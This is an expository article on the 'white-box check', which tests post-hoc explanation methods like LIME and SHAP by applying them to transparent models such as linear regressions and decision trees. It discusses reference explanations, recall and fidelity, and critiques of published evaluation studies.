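# The white-box check: testing post-hoc explanation methods on models whose reasoning is known

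## What the check is and the problem it answers

A machine learning model learns from past examples to turn an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a predicted chance of default. People can read some of these models from start to finish, but others are black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model may be a black box either because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret.

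A post-hoc explanation method produces an explanation of why an already trained model gave its output, usually as a list of input features with a score for each. The white-box check tests whether such explanations are true. A tester applies the method to a transparent model, whose exact computation anyone can read. The tester gives the method only the information it would have about a black box, then compares its explanation with what the model actually does.

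### An odd explanation can have two causes

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced an explanation method called LIME and tried it on a model that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model sorted 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. The fault was in the model, which had picked up a quirk of the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%.

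That diagnosis rested on the word counts and the new data as well as on LIME. Without that other evidence, a sound model with a faulty explanation method could also have explained the odd list of words. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lays out the combinations of sound and flawed models with sound and flawed explanations. Someone who judges by whether the explanation looks plausible reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. The wrong conclusions lead people to lose trust in a model that works or, worse, gain trust in one that doesn't.

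An explanation can look sensible and still misrepresent how the model works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a neural network. They trained a network on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. One popular method, Guided Backpropagation, still highlighted most of the digit, as a viewer would expect if the network had learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produces very similar pictures.

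Judging explanations by whether they looked reasonable was nevertheless common. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method, and 33% of those supported it only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 22% ran a study with human subjects. Such studies can also mislead, because people tend to prefer simple explanations that fit their expectations, and a model may not work the way people expect.

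### Trees, forests, and local and global explanations

The simplest transparent model is a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree instead sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests. It might test whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year and then, for those who do, whether they have missed a payment. Each route through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. For each test, the training algorithm chooses the feature and threshold that best separate the classes in the training data. The tests along an applicant's route show why the tree refused them.

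A random forest averages the votes of many trees. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data and considers only a random selection of features at each split. Any single tree is readable, but nobody can follow hundreds of them at once. Ribeiro and colleagues used a forest of 1,000 trees, trained on numerical encodings of text, as an example of a model that is impossible to interpret without a technique like theirs.

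A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the whole model. The two can disagree without either being wrong. In the loan tree above, missed payments may matter a great deal overall but play no part in refusing an applicant whose income was too low, because the tree never tested that applicant for missed payments. Most methods that Nauta and colleagues reviewed explain single predictions.

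### How LIME produces its scores

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs nothing from the model except outputs for chosen inputs. To explain the classification of one post, LIME does the following:

1. It represents the post as a list of the words present in it.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
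3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to these weighted results, using at most $K$ words.

The weights in the fitted linear model are the explanation. In symbols, with $f$ the model under study, $g$ the linear stand-in, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ its list of words, LIME looks for the $g$ that makes

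$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

as small as possible, where $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original input $x$. The user has to choose $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the weights fall off, as well as $K$ and the number of copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two ways this can fail because of how it is designed. If the model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain it, because the tone isn't in any one patch. A straight-line fit also won't be faithful if the model's output curves sharply even close to the input.

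### How SHAP produces its scores

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows its scores from the theory of cooperative games. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's average output when only the values of the features in $S$ are fixed. The score of feature $i$ is then

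$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the average output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the change from revealing feature $i$, averaged over all orderings.

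For example, suppose a model outputs 1 (approve) when an applicant has both a steady job and a clean record, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have a clean record. The average output across all applicants is then 1/4, which is SHAP's base value. For an applicant with both, revealing the job first raises the average by 1/4, to 1/2, and revealing the record then raises it by 1/2, to 1. In the other order the amounts swap, so each feature's score, its average over the two orders, is 3/8. The base value plus the two scores equals the model's output, 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.

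Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum "local accuracy". They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME also produces additive scores, but its weights $\pi_x$ are a heuristic choice and in general do not lead to Shapley values. LIME and SHAP can therefore give different scores for the same prediction even when both work as intended.

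The formula is slow to compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that an exact calculation runs over all $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features and that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every model is unlikely to exist. TreeSHAP is fast for trees and forests, but it has to read the structure of the trees, so the user of a true black box must estimate the values instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys ways to do this, including sampling feature combinations and KernelSHAP, which recovers the values through a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee's practical estimates also assume that features vary independently, which real features seldom do. A SHAP score can therefore mislead because of the estimate or the assumption, even where the formula suits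 the purpose.

Both methods describe the model rather than the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most methods of this kind compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. A high score for income therefore doesn't mean that a raise would get the applicant the loan.

### Correctness and completeness

Nauta and colleagues distinguish two ways a post-hoc explanation can be right. Correctness is how truthfully the explanation reflects the model ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the model it covers ("the whole truth"). Correctness does not depend on whether the model's predictions are accurate, so a correct explanation of a bad model shows the model's bad reasoning.

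They further divide completeness into output-completeness and reasoning-completeness. Output-completeness is how far the explanation accounts for the model's outputs, regardless of the reasoning behind them, and reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working it describes. A printout of every operation and parameter would be fully reasoning-complete. They place the global surrogate at the other extreme, because it is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's predictions without regard to how the black box reaches them.

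An explanation can easily have one of these properties and lack another. An image explanation that highlights a single relevant pixel may be correct, but one pixel is too little to account for the output. Highlighting the whole image accounts for the output, but most of the pixel scores are probably wrong. In the loan case, the two scores of 3/8 add up to the output but leave out the rule that the applicant needs both a job and a clean record.

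The vocabulary varies between authors, and "fidelity" causes the most confusion. Nauta and colleagues use it for agreement between a model's outputs and those of its explanation on the same inputs, which measures output-completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for correctness and completeness combined, because they consider the two hard to measure separately. Below, "fidelity" means agreement between outputs.

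### Why matching outputs is not enough

Fidelity is easy to measure, and some authors present it as evidence of correctness. Nauta and colleagues object that it doesn't measure the model's reasoning. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Since both features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Its explanation would be that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, which would be false despite the similar predictions. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model involving race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

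Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes *must* be wrong, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. This seems right for a surrogate that makes its own predictions, since any disagreement with the original model is an error. The argument is less convincing for a list of features, which can leave out most of the model and still contain nothing false. It shows only that the list is incomplete, which is a smaller fault than being wrong.

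There is also a theoretical reason not to infer a model's reasons from its outputs. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Anders and co-authors that for any classifier, one can build another that gives the same output on every instance in the data but has whatever explanation maps the builder chooses. Models with the same outputs can also differ in their reasons without anyone designing them to. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of pairs of models with identical predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the two rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was concentrated in pairs from different families, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. In the paper's illustration, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, but the top feature is prior convictions for one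 and age for the other.

"Identical predictions" here means the same yes-or-no answers on the same data. The models can still differ in how confident they are and in how they treat inputs outside the data, and SHAP's scores depend on both. If two models gave the same output on every possible input, a method that uses only inputs and outputs could not distinguish them, so it can't fairly be expected to recover differences in their internals.

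### The definition of the check and its record

If outputs can't settle whether an explanation is correct, the explanation has to be compared with the model's reasoning, which can't be seen in a black box. The white-box check therefore uses a model whose reasoning is known. As Nauta and colleagues define it, the tester trains a white-box model as the predictive model, applies the explanation method to it as if it were a black box, and compares the explanation with the model's true reasoning. They class the check as a test of correctness that also bears on reasoning-completeness, since the tester can see how much of the known reasoning the explanation contains.

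*An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) builds a credit model that converts exactly into a set of rules, then treats it as a black box. It uses Anchor, a method that also produces rules, to explain why the model predicted that certain loans would go bad. In the case shown, Anchor's rule led to the same prediction as the model by a different path. The paper concludes that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. One case is not enough to support that conclusion, but it does show that such a method can be wrong about a model while agreeing with its output, an error that no measure of fidelity would have revealed.

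A model can count as a "white box" even if a person can't understand all of it. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, require only that a program can extract each feature's precise contribution, so a fairly large additive model qualifies. Some testers stretch the term further. Nauta and colleagues mention a paper by Ramamurthy and co-authors that used a random forest and took the forest's own feature importance scores as the standard of comparison.

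Reviews have found few papers that use the check. Nauta and colleagues list seven. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review covers 362 publications and sorts their tests into 41 groups, list twelve. The lists overlap, and neither is complete, because the Nauta review stops at 2020 and the Dembinsky review includes only papers that proposed a test or a variant of one. The earliest of the twelve is the LIME paper, which tests the method on two kinds of transparent classifier. Others use linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks whose weights were set by hand. Nearly all this work concerns feature scores. DFKI, the German research centre that hosts an online version of the Dembinsky review, suggests that the check could extend to explanations that use examples or written text, but expects that scoring these automatically would be difficult.

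### Other ways to test an explanation

Most researchers have tested explanations by other means, which keep the black box and give up direct sight of its reasoning.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and explaining the same inputs again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on anything the network learned. Guided Backpropagation failed this test, while plain gradients (how much the output shifts for a tiny change in each pixel) passed. Passing is weak evidence, however, since an explanation can change along with the model and be wrong both times. The result also depends on the data. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on purpose-built tasks, with several objects in each image, Guided Backpropagation passed too.

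Deleting features is much more common, and Dembinsky and colleagues' largest group of such tests has 75 references. The tester blanks out the features that the explanation ranks highest, and the model's output should change faster than when features are removed in random order. But an input with missing features may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Retraining the model on the reduced data avoids this problem, but then the model being tested is not the one that was explained. Also, if two features carry the same information, deleting one may not change the output even though the model uses it.

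The white-box check most closely resembles the test on synthetic data. In that test, the researcher builds a dataset in which only one line of reasoning leads to the right answer, trains a black box on it, and compares the explanation with that reasoning. One such dataset contains artificial flowers whose classes differ only in the colour of one part, so a correct explanation should point to that part. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates three types of tabular data (linear, sparse nonlinear, and with interacting features) for which the true score of every feature can be derived for every case. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs its reference from interventions on the input. LIME and SHAP work similarly, so a reference of that kind may favour them.

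All synthetic tests of a black box assume that it learned the reasoning its makers intended. Nauta and colleagues advise testers to support this assumption by reporting near-perfect accuracy. That helps, but accuracy measures only outputs, and a network may have learned an unintended shortcut. With a transparent model, the tester can inspect its reasoning directly, which also removes the need for artificial data. *AGOP-IxG* starts from the premise that true feature scores are unavailable on real tabular data. This is true for an opaque model, but the scores can be worked out for a linear model or a small tree trained on the same table.

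The drawback of the check is that it tests the method on a model that needs no post-hoc explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues put the check in their most restrictive category, among tests that require a special set-up. They consider such tests more useful to researchers judging a method in general than to practitioners with one particular model to explain.

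## The steps of the check and the choice of a transparent model

Most of the decisions in a white-box check come before the explanation method runs at all. In order, the steps are:

1. Choose a class of transparent model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, and set any limit on its size.
2. Train the model on part of a dataset and hold the rest back.
3. Derive the reference explanation for each held-out input from the model's internals.
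4. Put the model behind an interface that gives the explanation method only what it would get from a black box.
5. Fix the method's settings and run it on the held-out inputs.
6. Score each explanation against its reference.
7. Put a few trivial explainers, such as one that names features at random, through the same test.

The tester fixes the reference before generating explanations because a model's internals often support more than one reference. In a linear model, the tester could rank features by their weights, or by their weights multiplied by their values in the input. The two rankings can differ, and a tester who has already seen LIME's explanation may find good reasons to prefer the ranking that agrees with it. The tester also needs a rule for inputs whose reference is empty, such as a product review with none of the words the model uses, because the explanation then has no features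 to recover.

Held-out inputs are the better choice for the check, because people usually want explanations of new inputs, and because a tester who adjusted a method's settings on one set of inputs should test it on another. They matter less here than they do for measuring accuracy, since the reference is just as exact for inputs the model trained on.

### The LIME test of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the check in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained models to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. From each set, they used 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing. The models received each review as a "bag of words", which records the words that occur but not their order.

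One model was a sparse logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in the review and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. "Sparse" means that most of the weights are exactly zero. The experiment's code, available as *lime experiments*, achieves this with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes the less useful ones to zero during training. The other model was a decision tree. Ribeiro and colleagues trained both models to use at most ten words for any one review, and could then list the "truly important" words for every review in the test set.

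They compared four explainers, each with a budget of ten words:

- LIME, with 15,000 altered copies of each review.
- Parzen, an older method that builds a smooth approximation of the classifier. It names the ten words for which the output changes most steeply.
- A greedy procedure, which keeps deleting the word that contributes most to the predicted class until the prediction changes or it has deleted ten words.
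- A random choice of ten words.

The score was recall, the share of the truly important words that the explanation named. If $T$ is the set of true words for a review and $E$ the set of words in the explanation, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|T|},$$

which they averaged over the test reviews. LIME's recall was above 90% for both models on both datasets. Parzen's was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues put down to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many features. The greedy procedure did about as well as parzen on logistic regression but substantially worse on trees.

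They explain the greedy result by noting that changing one word often has no effect on a tree's prediction. Suppose a tree calls every review containing "waste" negative, and tests the remaining reviews for "boring", which also makes them negative. If a review contains both words, the tree uses only "waste". But deleting "waste" sends the review to the second test, and the prediction stays negative. Deleting one word at a time therefore doesn't show which word the tree used. The greedy procedure probably also lost recall because it stops as soon as the prediction flips, so it may return one or two words where the other explainers return ten.

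### How much the 90% figure means

Recall does not penalise an explanation for naming words that the model ignores. How much this matters depends on how many words the model actually used. For an internship report, *How do you explain that?*, Maas (2020) reran the experiment from the published code, added SHAP to the comparison and counted these words. The limit of ten applied to the review for which the model used the most words, so the average was far lower, at two or three words per review for logistic regression and only about 1.5 for the tree. The trees contained over 200 different words, but only a few of them are tested on the path to a leaf for any one review.

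A ten-word explanation could therefore include many words the model ignores. If a review has two true words, a list that contains both gets 100% recall even though the other eight are wrong. Its precision, the share of named words that are true, is 20%. For the trees, average precision could not have exceeded about 15% for any explainer that always named ten words. Maas's reason for not scoring precision is that an explainer that has to name ten words can't reach 100% when the model uses fewer. That's a fair objection to using precision here, but I think the problem is the fixed length of the list.

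 A shorter list, or a score that counts only the highest-ranked words, would have avoided the problem.

LIME gives each word a weight, and a good explanation would give words the model ignored weights close to zero. Recall doesn't take these weights into account. The 2016 result is good evidence that LIME seldom missed a word these models used, but it doesn't show how far a reader could trust the words LIME named.

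Maas also made the test harder by letting the logistic regression use more words, on average about ten per review for books and DVDs and seven for a third dataset, kitchen products. Every explainer's recall fell. SHAP no longer found all the true words, as it had in the original version, and parzen's recall on books dropped by more than 20%. Maas left the tree unchanged because he thought a tree built to use ten words per review would be unlike any that normal training produces.

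The ranking of the methods depended on the model, with SHAP doing best on logistic regression and LIME on the trees. Maas suggests that SHAP does worse on trees because it assumes features are independent. Correlations between words can't fully explain the difference, because both models used the same reviews. In a tree, one word's effect can depend on another, which probably plays a part. On logistic regression for kitchen products, parzen beat LIME in the original version of the test. Ribeiro and colleagues had left that dataset out of their paper for lack of space, saying its results were similar. Maas used newer software, so the two runs may not match exactly, but testers who report only some of their datasets should at least give the numbers for the rest.

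### Why trivial explainers belong in the test

A random explainer shows what score to expect by chance. If it picks $K$ of $p$ available features, it recovers a share $K/p$ of the true ones on average, however many true ones there are. Its average recall is 10% when it picks ten words from a review with 100 different words, and 83% when it picks ten columns from a table with twelve. A recall of 90% is therefore far above chance for the review but only slightly above it for the table.

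Maas dropped the random explainer because it produces a list without scores, but it would have been useful in another part of the report, which repeats the test on artificial tables with 50 columns. On the tables where some columns were combinations of others, parzen's recall fell below 15%. Maas describes these scores only as the lowest, but ten columns picked at random would have recovered 20% on average, so parzen did worse than chance.

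Random choice is a weak baseline, but a tester can easily add stronger ones. One always names the features that the model uses most often across the dataset, whatever the input. A local method that can't beat it hasn't shown that it can explain individual predictions. Another baseline ranks features by how strongly they correlate with the labels in the training data, without using the model. A method that only matches this baseline may be describing the data instead of the model. People often confuse the two when they read explanations of black boxes as well.

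### What access the method gets

The method should have the same access to the transparent model as it would have to the black boxes it is meant for. For text, LIME needs only the review, a function that returns the model's output for any altered copy, and its own settings, so it gets no weights, tree structure or labels.

The tester still has to decide what the function returns. LIME can work with either a probability or a yes-or-no answer, but a yes-or-no answer carries much less information, because most small changes to a review won't flip it. If the intended black box returns only decisions, a check that supplies probabilities makes LIME's task easier than it will be in practice.

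Methods for tables usually need data as well. The R package lime builds its explainer from the training data and the model. The version of LIME that Maas used for tables draws the numerical values in its altered copies from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training data. SHAP needs background data to stand in for the features it leaves out, and Maas condensed this to ten representative clusters to keep the computation manageable. Using the training data in these ways is allowed if the eventual user would have it too. Someone studying another company's secret model wouldn't, so for that case the tester should supply a separate sample.

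Maas excluded TreeSHAP because it uses the structure of the trees. This was right for a comparison of methods that need only inputs and outputs. But a bank that wants to explain its own forest has access to the trees, so TreeSHAP is a legitimate candidate.

An explainer's settings can also leak information about the reference. Ribeiro and colleagues gave every explainer a budget of ten words, which was also the maximum their models could use. Nobody would know that number for a black box. The leak did little harm here because most reviews had far fewer true words, but setting each review's budget to its exact number of true words would reveal much of the answer.

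The size of LIME's neighbourhood, set by $\sigma$, matters more. According to the documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, a different size can produce the opposite explanation. A tester who tries several sizes and keeps the one whose explanation best matches the reference has used information that no user of a black box could have. The tester can legitimately choose the size by how well LIME's linear model fits the outputs for the altered copies, which anyone can measure on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues say they chose the settings for LIME and parzen by cross-validation, but they don't say which score they were trying to improve.

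### Which transparent model to use

The more a transparent model resembles the black boxes people want explained, the harder it usually is to say exactly what its reasoning was. The main candidates compare as follows.

| Model | How exact the reference is | How hard the test is | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Exact, once the tester fixes a baseline | Easy for methods that produce additive scores | A smooth model close to one input |
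| Additive model | Exact, with the same condition | Harder, because effects can curve | Smooth models with few interactions |
| Decision tree | Exact for the path, but scores need a further choice | Hard, with sudden jumps and interactions | Forests and other collections of trees |
| Rule set | Exact for the rules that apply, though several may apply at once | Hard for feature scores, more natural for methods that produce rules | Systems with explicit cut-offs |
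| Network with hand-set weights | Exact for the function its designer built in | As hard as the designer makes it | Neural networks, on a very small scale |
| Random forest | No agreed reference for a single prediction | Hard | Black boxes in common use on tables |

Testing on a linear model is most useful for catching bad methods. LIME's explanation is itself a linear model, so it already has the right form, and a failure would be strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, though perhaps not as weak as it looks. The web page *LIME* uses only six words to explain how a complicated random forest handles one post, and near that post the forest behaves roughly like a linear model. If black boxes often behave this way, which one post can't establish, a test on linear models covers a good part of what LIME has to do.

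An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For example, the predicted risk of an accident might fall with a driver's age until 50 and then rise. This is harder for LIME, which has to fit a straight line to the curve, but no feature changes the effect of another. In a tree, one feature can change the effect of another. The path through the tree shows exactly which words the tree tested for a review, but not how much each one mattered. To rank the words on a path, Maas could use only their importance in the tree as a whole, which Maas concedes is an imperfect guide to a single review.

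This difficulty is worse in a forest, because there is no agreed way to combine hundreds of paths into one account of a prediction. The forest's own importance scores don't provide that account, since they describe the whole model, not individual predictions.

Testers can also combine classes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) divides the input space with a known decision tree and labels the points in each region by a separate linear rule with known weights. The paper uses this construction to generate training data, but a tester could use it directly as the transparent model. The reference would then be exact within each region and change at the borders. A LIME neighbourhood that crossed a border would mix points labelled by different rules, so the tester could check whether the neighbourhood was too large.

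A transparent model of any class has to use the same features as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues' forest took numerical encodings of the reviews as input, so even a perfect account of its reasoning would have been in terms of those numbers, and a tester couldn't have compared it directly with a list of words.

### Size and accuracy

Carmichael and Scheirer's definition allows a transparent model to be too large for a person to grasp. This doesn't hinder the check, because a program derives the references and scores the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model isn't interpretable to a user when hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, but the check can still use such a model. It can also use Maas's trees, with their 200 or more words, since a program can find any review's path immediately. Larger models often make better tests, as the harder version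 of the logistic regression showed. A model is unsuitable when there is no definite way to derive a reference from its internals, which is why a forest of 100 small trees causes more trouble than a linear model with 10,000 weights.

The model's accuracy matters less than in a test on synthetic data, because the reference comes from the model itself rather than from a rule the model may have failed to learn. If a decision tree has learned that reviews containing "Tuesday" are negative, "Tuesday" belongs in the reference, and an explanation that names "boring" instead is wrong.

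A very poor model can still make a poor test. If training fails and the tree gives every review the same answer without checking any words, there is no reasoning to recover. Training on real data also affects which features the model relies on. When two words usually occur together, a sparse model may use one and ignore the other, and an explanation method then has to work out which one the model uses. A tester could set the weights at random and get an equally exact reference, but random weights might seldom produce the cases that make a trained model hard to explain.

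## Linear and additive models: deriving the reference explanation

A linear model is easy to read, but its weights don't settle what the reference explanation of a single prediction should be. Take a model with three features,

$$f(a,b,c)=3a-2b+0c,$$

and suppose that the features average 2, 1 and 5 across the data. For the input (1, 3, 9) the model outputs 3 − 6 + 0 = −3, and for the average input it outputs 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. A tester could defend at least three references:

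| Reference | a | b | c | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, $w_i$ | 3 | −2 | 0 | How much does the output change if the feature rises by one unit? |
| Product, $w_i x_i$ | 3 | −6 | 0 | How much does the feature add, compared with a value of zero? |
| Contribution relative to the mean, $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ | −3 | −4 | 0 | How much does the feature add, compared with its average value? |

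If we go by the coefficients, $a$ matters more than $b$ and raises the output. If we instead compare the input with the average, $b$ matters more and $a$ lowers the output, because this input has less of $a$ than usual. Both descriptions of the model are correct. The products add up to the output, −3, while the contributions relative to the mean add up to −7, the difference between this output and the average one.

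Each reference also depends on something other than the model's behaviour. Recording $b$ in tens instead of units changes its coefficient from −2 to −20 without changing any prediction. The product of coefficient and value depends on where the scale has its zero, so a temperature in Celsius gives a different product from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The contribution relative to the mean stays the same under both changes, but the tester has to specify which group the mean is taken over, because an applicant's income may be below the average for all applicants and above the average for those the bank refused.

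All three references show that the model ignores $c$, so a test that checks only which features the model uses can mostly avoid choosing between them. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the choice in their 2016 test of LIME. Their features were also unusually simple, since a review either contains a word or doesn't. Deleting a word changes its value from 1 to 0, so its coefficient and its product are the same number. The choice matters when a tester compares signs, ranks or amounts on numerical features.

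### What LIME and SHAP estimate

On a linear model, SHAP estimates the contributions relative to the mean. Revealing that $a$ is 1 changes the average output by $-3$ whichever features were revealed before it, so the average over the orderings is also $-3$. This holds for the usual version of SHAP, which treats the features as independent.

LIME estimates slopes, but on tabular data it first rescales every feature by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so each weight is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. If the standard deviation were 0.5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, a perfect LIME explanation would give weights of 1.5 for $a$ and −4 for $b$. It would rank $b$ first, although $b$ has the smaller coefficient.

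In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) object that two earlier studies judged both methods against the raw coefficients of a linear regression. By that standard, an exact SHAP explanation of the input above would seem to have the wrong sign for $a$ and the wrong order for $a$ and $b$. For a feature spread evenly around its mean, the sign would look wrong on about half of all inputs.

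They fix this by converting the scores before comparing them. They divide LIME's weight by the standard deviation and multiply it by the feature's value, which gives the product. They add the feature's average contribution to SHAP's score, which also gives the product: −3 + 6 = 3 for $a$, and −4 − 2 = −6 for $b$. They also turn off LIME's option to cut numerical features into ranges, because LIME's weights are not slopes when it is on.

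### Log-odds and probabilities

A logistic regression computes a total, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converts it into a probability $p$. The contributions add up exactly in log-odds but not in probabilities, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability less when the probability is already near 0 or 1.

Suppose the model above outputs log-odds. The probability is then 98.2% for the average input and 4.7% for the input (1, 3, 9). If $a$ changes first, the probability drops by 25 points, from 98.2% to 73.1%. If $a$ changes after $b$, it drops by 45 points, from 50% to 4.7%. Averaged over the two orders, $a$ accounts for 35 points of the drop and $b$ for 58. The ratio of $a$'s share to $b$'s is about 3 to 5 in probability, compared with 3 to 4 in log-odds.

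Slopes also change, because the slope of the probability is $w_i\,p(1-p)$, which for $a$ is 0.75 at a probability of 50% but only 0.14 at 4.7%. LIME's scores therefore shrink where the model is confident, even though the weights are the same everywhere. A tester who derives the reference in log-odds should also give the explanation method a function that returns log-odds. If the users' black box returns only probabilities, the reference has to be in probabilities too and is no longer a simple list of products.

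### A test on forty datasets

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, used the products as their reference. They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets and classifiers on another 20, and applied the explanation methods to the classifiers' log-odds. The classifiers were logistic regression and naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve to each feature within each class and compares how well each class's curves fit the case. The log-odds of naive Bayes also add up feature by feature, but each term is a curve instead of a straight line.

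In an earlier version, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, defend this reference as the only decomposition that the model itself uses. That isn't quite right, because

$$w_0+\sum_i w_ix_i=\Big(w_0+\sum_i w_i\mu_i\Big)+\sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

The contributions in a linear model can be calculated by multiplying each weight by its input or by the input's difference from its average. Both methods use the same weights and give the same log-odds, but the first uses zero as the baseline. Suppose a logistic regression has two yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 0.422 and an average of one half. For the input (1, 0), the first method gives contributions of 0.422 and 0, while the second gives 0.211 and −0.211. The second input lowers the log-odds compared with a typical case, but the first method gives it a contribution of zero.

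They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in output. The score was the rank correlation between the sizes of the explanation's scores and those of the reference, ignoring signs. It is 1 when the two orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were:

| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
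|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP pass the test on linear regression, but that nobody should trust them for high-stakes classification. The second conclusion goes further than these results support. A logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so explaining it should be about as easy as explaining a linear regression. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the methods do worse on classification because they explain probabilities, or because classifiers have more complex boundaries between classes. But the methods received log-odds in these tests, and a logistic regression has a flat boundary.

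The results for individual datasets suggest another cause. On the six classification datasets with only numerical features, LIME's scores for logistic regression average 0.84 and SHAP's average 0.68. On the fourteen with at least one categorical feature, such as occupation, both averages are about 0.01. Even a mediocre explanation of a linear function should do better than that, so the problem is more likely in how the study encoded or compared the categorical features. Differences between the two versions of the study also suggest this. LPI's scores for logistic regression are identical to three decimals in both versions on the six numerical datasets, but they changed on all fourteen others. On the Titanic data, the score went from 0.740 to −0.043.

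The choice of reference may account for part of this. A categorical feature becomes a set of columns containing zeros and ones. The product is zero for every category that a case doesn't belong to, while SHAP gives those categories a score, because not belonging to them differs from the average. The two references coincide for the numerical features, because the study had rescaled them to a mean of zero. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 instead lowered LIME's average for logistic regression from 0.258 to 0.165, though the models' accuracy hardly changed. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that LIME's explanations got worse, because moving the zero point also changes the reference.

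There is a second puzzle in the results for linear regression. On a linear function, LPI's score for a feature is

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_{k,i}-x_i)=w_i(\mu_i-x_i),$$

where $x_{k,i}$ is the feature's value in case $k$. This is SHAP's score with the sign reversed. Since the study ignores signs, the two methods should have nearly tied, but on a dataset called Quakes SHAP scored 0.845 and LPI −0.105. Rahnama and colleagues take LPI's lower average as evidence that additive explanations suit linear models better. It is probably evidence about how the study computed the scores.

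A tester can catch such problems with little effort by calculating the exact SHAP values for a linear model directly and scoring them with the same comparison used for the explainer's output. If the exact values don't get a perfect score, the tester needs to fix the comparison before using it to judge the explainer.

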